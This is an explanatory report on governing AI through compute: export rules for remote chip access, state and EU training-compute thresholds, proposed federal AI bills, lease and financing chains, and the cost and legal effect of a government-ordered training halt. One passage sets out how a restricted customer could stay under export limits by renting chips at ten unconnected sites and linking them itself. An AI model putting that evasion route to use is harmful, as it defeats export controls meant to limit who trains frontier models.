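Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the supplier files certain information with BIS. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to select TikTok videos, but its suppliers would need licenses for a large chatbot project. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it, because BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that the exemption ends after 90 days.

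In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for clouds inside the United States. It would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks.

The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the November 2026 export rule does not revive the proposal. Even in its original form, the proposal would have given the government little information about OpenAI or Anthropic, because it applied only to foreign customers.

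### Data-center owners

The November rule requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get a license for a change of use. This clearly covers a company that owns both the building and the chips. It is harder to apply to a landlord that supplies only land, power and a building shell, because the landlord has no chips to transfer and may not know who rents the chips in its building.

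Governments abroad can ask data-center owners for more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures to spot a site that uses far too little power for the number of chips it imported, which might mean the chips had gone elsewhere.

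Owners in the United States have no comparable federal duty. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a package of bills from Senator Mark Warner that would bring data-center infrastructure and frontier models under mandatory federal oversight. One bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models.

### Labs

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to identify the most capable models.

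| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| In force for these models | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |
| Who has the duties | The model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market | The developer, with more duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model | Publish safety plans and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents |

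The 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example would reach the EU threshold in nine days and the threshold in California's SB 53 in 90 days. SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses to modify a model after its first training run.

A compute provider has no duty under either law to count a customer's operations, report them or stop a run that crosses the threshold. The EU law uses "provider" to mean the company that supplies the model, so Google has duties for Gemini but does not become responsible for Claude by renting TPUs to Anthropic. Regulators therefore depend on the lab's own figures for its training compute.

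CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. The operator of a computing cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, applies only to developers.

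### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three federal proposals would go further than SB 53. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
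| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for some of a model's unintended actions |

Hashim and colleagues describe duties for AI developers in all three, but none for companies that only provide computing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the first version of the FRONTIER Act also put its main duties on companies that train frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still have duties under these bills if their own models qualified.

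The SAFE AI Act would affect compute providers most, though indirectly. It would let the regulator require labs to set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models," and computing power is an obvious input. A lab under such a limit might have to rent less computing power or use more of its capacity to serve customers. To check the lab's figures, the regulator would need the cloud companies' cooperation or the legal power to demand their billing records.

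Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The White House has moved faster, with its SI Force giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### What the rules leave uncovered in a layered lease

At Beacon Point in Texas, Anthropic is the only company in the chain whose role brings it under current AI laws. Because the site is in the United States, the November export rule does not require Hut 8, Nvidia or Lambda to identify Anthropic or report how much computing it uses.

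A guarantor has no duty under these laws merely for promising to pay, because it does not ship chips or control who uses them. This is true even when the project could not borrow without the guarantee. Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner, for example, does not oblige it to find out what Anthropic trains there. But a guarantor that took over a failed neocloud's chips abroad would need a license to provide restricted customers with more than the permitted amount of computing. Nvidia already has duties as a seller when it guarantees a foreign project that buys its chips.

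These laws also largely do not cover an SPV that owns chips in the United States. AI XPV Platform owns the TPUs that Anthropic leases, but neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act gives it duties as a lessor. The November rule could apply to a similar SPV abroad, because it requires a license for a change of use even from a party that took no part in the original sale. But the SPV would depend on the cloud operator for information about the customers.

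Lenders could fill some of this gap through their contracts. The law firm Katten recommends that they check customers before lending and treat export violations as a possible default, though the rule does not require either step. Under such terms, an operator that served a restricted customer could lose its financing before the government acted. Lenders also have their own reason to pay attention to export controls, which limit where they can resell chips after a default.

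The sub-lessor, which rents capacity from one company and leases it to another, is the hardest to monitor. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule covers access through intermediaries. Sellers must obtain the checks that the data center runs on its customers, but if a customer is a reseller, those checks may identify only the reseller.

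A restricted customer could also stay under the limit by using several sub-lessors. If it rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, no single site would exceed the limit, but the customer would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit. Combining all 7,000 in one training run would probably make the sites linked data centers under the rule, but the operators might not know if the customer connected them with its own software. The customer could also run separate experiments or serve users from each site without linking them.

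## Could a government use the compute supply to slow or stop frontier development?

A government with the right legal powers could stop most large training runs at US labs within days by ordering the labs to stop and requiring their cloud companies to check that they had. No US AI law gives the government that power, although three proposals in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models. Limits on chip sales, new sites or credit would work much more slowly, because they mainly affect future capacity.

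### The case for compute as a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that developing advanced AI takes a lot of computing power, and that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Governments can detect large clusters and measure computing power. Because chips are physical, governments can also keep them from particular users, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production. A government could therefore see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

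Frontier development still requires compute in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars to develop and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should put the US labs about 13 months ahead.

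A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. If that holds, a government that halved a lab's computing power would set the lab back by only about three months.

A large data center is easy to detect, but it is harder to tell what it is being used for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Researchers have identified most undisguised training from power and chip readings, though not yet at the scale of a frontier lab. The article therefore goes too far in arguing that a data center training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

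A government can most easily deny chips to a lab that rents them from a cloud company, because the company can close the lab's account. But Google would have to enforce an order against itself, and no ordinary cloud operator could cut off Anthropic's leased TPUs.

The computing power used to train a model can be measured, but it has become a poorer guide to what the model can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese report on statements by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

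The concentration of supply has held up best. TSMC makes at least 83% of AI chips, and Nvidia designs about 65%. But TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean, so the United States relies partly on its allies and on export rules that apply to foreign-made chips.

### Four places to act

The table compares the options for a US government. The timings are estimates based on the supply chain's contracts and construction times.

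| Point of action | Who must comply | When it would take effect | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers and server makers | Within months, but only on growth | All installed chips |
| New power and sites | Utilities, landlords and builders | After one to several years | Every site that already has power |
| Cloud service | Hyperscalers and large neoclouds | Within hours or days | Chips that labs run themselves |
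| Credit and guarantees | Lenders, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom | After months or years | Finished sites, and projects that hyperscalers pay for in cash |

A ban on chip sales would leave the labs with a great deal of computing power. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the speed and utilization in Heim and colleagues' example, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Under a ban, the labs' computing power would stop quadrupling each year and would shrink as old chips failed. The ban would also hurt many other companies, since the five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

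Limits on **new power and sites** would take effect even more slowly. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some sites due in 2027 are already under construction. If officials refused only new permits, the labs might see little effect before 2028. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give broad bans on new data centers as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a public backlash against AI could produce.

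A government could act almost immediately by having cloud companies cut off a lab's service, and it would have to deal with only a few companies. But closing the lab's account would also cut off the lab's customers. The government could instead order the lab to stop only its training and require the cloud company to report how the lab was using the chips. The lab could then keep serving customers, but the order would depend on monitoring that nobody has proved at this scale.

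The sell-off in late 2026 gives some idea of what restricting credit and guarantees would do. It hurt the neoclouds, but Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from the public in November. Restricting guarantees could stop projects such as OpenAI's Ohio campus or Nscale's site in West Virginia, but the labs would try to get the lost capacity from hyperscalers, which can build without a guarantor.

### What a 90-day halt would leave payable

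If a government ordered Anthropic to stop training and research for 90 days but let it keep serving customers, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the full amount under its take-or-pay contracts and leases.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments due in the 12 months from September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Due in 90 days, if spread evenly | $17.4 billion |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at 66% | $11.6 billion |
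| The same share if safety research may continue | $10.9 billion |

The 66% comes from the first half of 2026, and the estimate assumes it still holds and applies to every payment. It is a minimum for training, research and internal use combined, but some internal use, such as employees asking Claude for help with office work, could probably continue. The last row uses a figure from Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), which reports that in one week in July, safety work took up 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

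Anthropic's actual bill for the third quarter of 2026 gives a lower estimate of about $6.5 billion, which is 66% of the $9.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. About half of the bill was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic could perhaps stop renewing. The higher estimate is more realistic for 2027, because much larger contracts will have started by then.

Canceling the SpaceX contract would not help Anthropic during the halt. Even after the initial periods end, Anthropic must give 90 days' notice. If it gave notice on the first day of the halt, it would keep paying until the halt ended, then lose the chips just as it was allowed to train again.

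Anthropic could afford a halt of this length, since $11.6 billion is about 9% of the cash and short-term investments it held in September. During a year-long halt, it would have to pay about $47 billion for the same uses. If the year fell between late 2027 and 2030, when its payments average $116 billion a year, it would have to pay about $77 billion.

Anthropic could also recover some of the money by using more of its chips to serve customers, who want more computing power than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware. To cover the whole $11.6 billion, it would need about 68% more revenue than in the third quarter. Zvi reports that revenue grew by about 45% in that quarter, so a 68% increase is a lot to expect in 90 days, but a large part of that increase seems possible.

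Take-or-pay contracts therefore make it expensive for a lab to leave chips idle, but much less expensive to use them for something else. A lab has a strong reason to fight an order that closes its data centers, but less reason to fight one that only moves capacity from training models to serving them, provided its competitors must do the same. If they didn't have to, the lab's models would fall behind and its customers would leave.

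Anthropic is already slowing its own frontier development to a limited extent. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company moved staff to safety and security.

### Would a government order excuse payment?

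Anthropic has disclosed that it can end some contracts if the supplier breaches them or delivers late, and that it can end the SpaceX contract by giving notice. It has not disclosed a right to end any contract because of a regulatory order. The full contracts may contain a clause on changes in the law, but such clauses often excuse a failure to deliver and not a failure to pay.

Without such a clause, general contract law would apply. US courts can excuse a company if a government order makes it impracticable to do what it promised. An order to stop training would not prevent Anthropic from paying its bills, so this defense would probably fail.

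Anthropic could also argue that the order had destroyed the main purpose of the contract. Courts seldom accept that argument when the contract still has substantial value, and Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers. It would struggle to show that nobody could have foreseen the order, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter about slowing AI development in July 2026, a month before Anthropic agreed to the Nscale contract.

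The result might be different if the government ordered a cloud company to cut off service. The order would probably excuse the cloud company from supplying Anthropic, and Anthropic would have a good argument that it owed nothing for computing it could not get. The cloud company would then bear the loss, followed by its lenders and guarantors, and a neocloud with CoreWeave's debts could fail within months.

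Equipment leases are harder to escape. Many require the customer to pay rent whatever happens to the equipment, and Anthropic has disclosed no way out of the Broadcom leases except default. Congress could specify in the law who pays for idle capacity, although suppliers that lost money might sue for compensation.

### Progress without more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year.

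*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, so a lab needs only a sixth as much computing power to reach the same level a year later. The LessWrong forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives 16-fold to 60-fold for companies catching up with a level someone else has already reached. The table starts from a model that takes 60,000 H100s 90 days to train, or about 10²⁶ operations.

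| Yearly improvement | H100s needed one year later | Time until a tenth of the chips is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 10,000 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3,750 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1,000 | 7 months |

The sixfold estimate is better supported. A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the higher numbers depend mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency.

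Even a sixfold gain each year is fast enough to undermine a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, as Anthropic proposed, would offset about 15 months of progress. After 31 months, 600 H100s could do the work of the original 60,000. They would draw less than one megawatt and fall under the limit in the November export rule, which takes 758 H100s to exceed.

Progress may also be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed data that OpenAI published on how well its pretrained models, before any further training, predict text from its own codebase. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The trend alone does not show how much of the speedup came from better algorithms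 and how much from more chips.

Defenders of compute controls reasonably argue that researchers at the frontier need chips to test new algorithms. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a shortage of computing power could hold progress to its current speed even as AI automates research. Limiting a lab's total research computing power would then slow algorithmic progress too, while limiting the size of a single training run would not.

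That reply does not address the problem of small developers copying methods that are already public. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the same forum, backslashN (2026) applies this problem to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project. According to backslashN, the plan would make new algorithms public because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, there may soon be too many such clusters to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its strongest ones may have needed more.

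Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes control of computing resources as central to AI governance, but treats better algorithms as a second route to more capable AI. Compute controls can therefore delay frontier development, but they can keep a given capability out of reach for long only if officials keep lowering the thresholds and can find much smaller clusters.

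### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (later more than 1,300) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they want governments to have the tools ready because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

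Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators with employee-like access inside the labs
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI
- a way to pace the frontier as a whole

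Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

Amodei wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He does not want the law to cap computing power, and he has not said where the capability thresholds should be.

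Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants to pause that research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgments about which models are too dangerous, given the state of the science. A compute cap requires fewer such judgments, but it also restricts harmless research.

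Lifland's group modeled how long different measures would delay AI that could fully automate AI research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the 14-day period Anthropic is trying out would delay it by about two weeks. A six-week delay to one pretraining run, like Anthropic's, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but their order makes sense and suggests that stopping only the largest training runs would achieve little.

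OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

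Fist and colleagues at IFP propose that the government set danger thresholds for automated research. A lab that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Plan A would pause frontier research for a couple of years under an agreement between the United States and China. Semafor's *View* argues that existing models could still bring years of growth during the pause, given enough new data centers. Both proposals would keep the chips in use, so they fit the labs' take-or-pay contracts much better than a shutdown would.

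Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control."

### If only the United States slows down

Chinese models trail US ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk. The true gap may be closer to nine, because US labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of their 13-month disadvantage through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

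If each doubling of computing power moves a lab ahead by about three months, as estimated, cutting US labs' computing power by three-quarters would set them back about six and a half months, which is most of their present lead over Chinese labs. But Chinese labs would also slow down, because they would have fewer new US models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

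Labs could not easily escape US controls by moving abroad. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, delivered no more than about 5% of new AI computing power in late 2025, and US export rules cover most of the rest. Foreign supply would become a bigger problem over several years, particularly if US restrictions led other countries to invest more in their own chips.

Amodei wants to widen the United States' lead so that it has time to slow down. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lifland replies that making AI safe will probably require an agreement with China, because it will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that more export controls would change American minds about slowing down. Officials and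 experts in Washington could not tell her how large a lead would be enough.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has embraced Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. The two countries have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a shared limit on computing power.

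### Who would hold the power, and who depends on the money

A government that could cut off a lab's chips could also use that power to punish a critic or help a favored company. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed compute controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. Fist and colleagues advise against creating any regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

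Others suspect that the leading labs want regulation because it would protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors.

Amodei would limit the law to frontier companies and require a defined administrative process for blocking a model. Transformer similarly argued in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) that compute thresholds spare small companies from rules meant for the largest models. That argument weakens as thresholds fall and smaller developers pass them. A defined process with a right of appeal would also limit abuse, but it would slow the government's response in an emergency.

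Governments also have a financial reason to hesitate. Insurers, mutual funds and banks hold large amounts of AI debt, so an order that left data centers unused could cause losses far beyond the labs. A rule that kept existing models in service would cause less damage, but it would still hurt investors who had invested expecting years of rapid growth. Their losses would increase the longer a government waited.

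### Could a public rescue carry safety conditions?

If a large neocloud failed, the government might lend it money or guarantee its debts, and it could attach conditions beyond repayment. The US government limited executive pay at the banks and carmakers it rescued in 2008 and 2009, and the 2022 CHIPS Act barred companies that took its subsidies from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

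A cloud company could agree by contract to identify its customers, record their computing use, meet a security standard and stop service on a regulator's lawful order. The government might therefore not need a new AI law, though it would probably need Congress to approve the money.

Such conditions would apply only to companies that needed help, and even CoreWeave provides only a small part of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted. A lab that disliked the conditions could move its most sensitive work to Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which are unlikely to need a rescue. The cloud company's existing contracts might also prevent it from sharing customer data or interrupting service, unless the lab agreed to new terms or a bankruptcy court let the company drop the old ones.

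Officials would also negotiate in a hurry, mainly to keep the data centers open. Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and lenders can often keep a working site running without a bailout. If the government did step in, it would depend on the labs' rent to recover its money, and ordering the labs to stop training could put that rent at risk.
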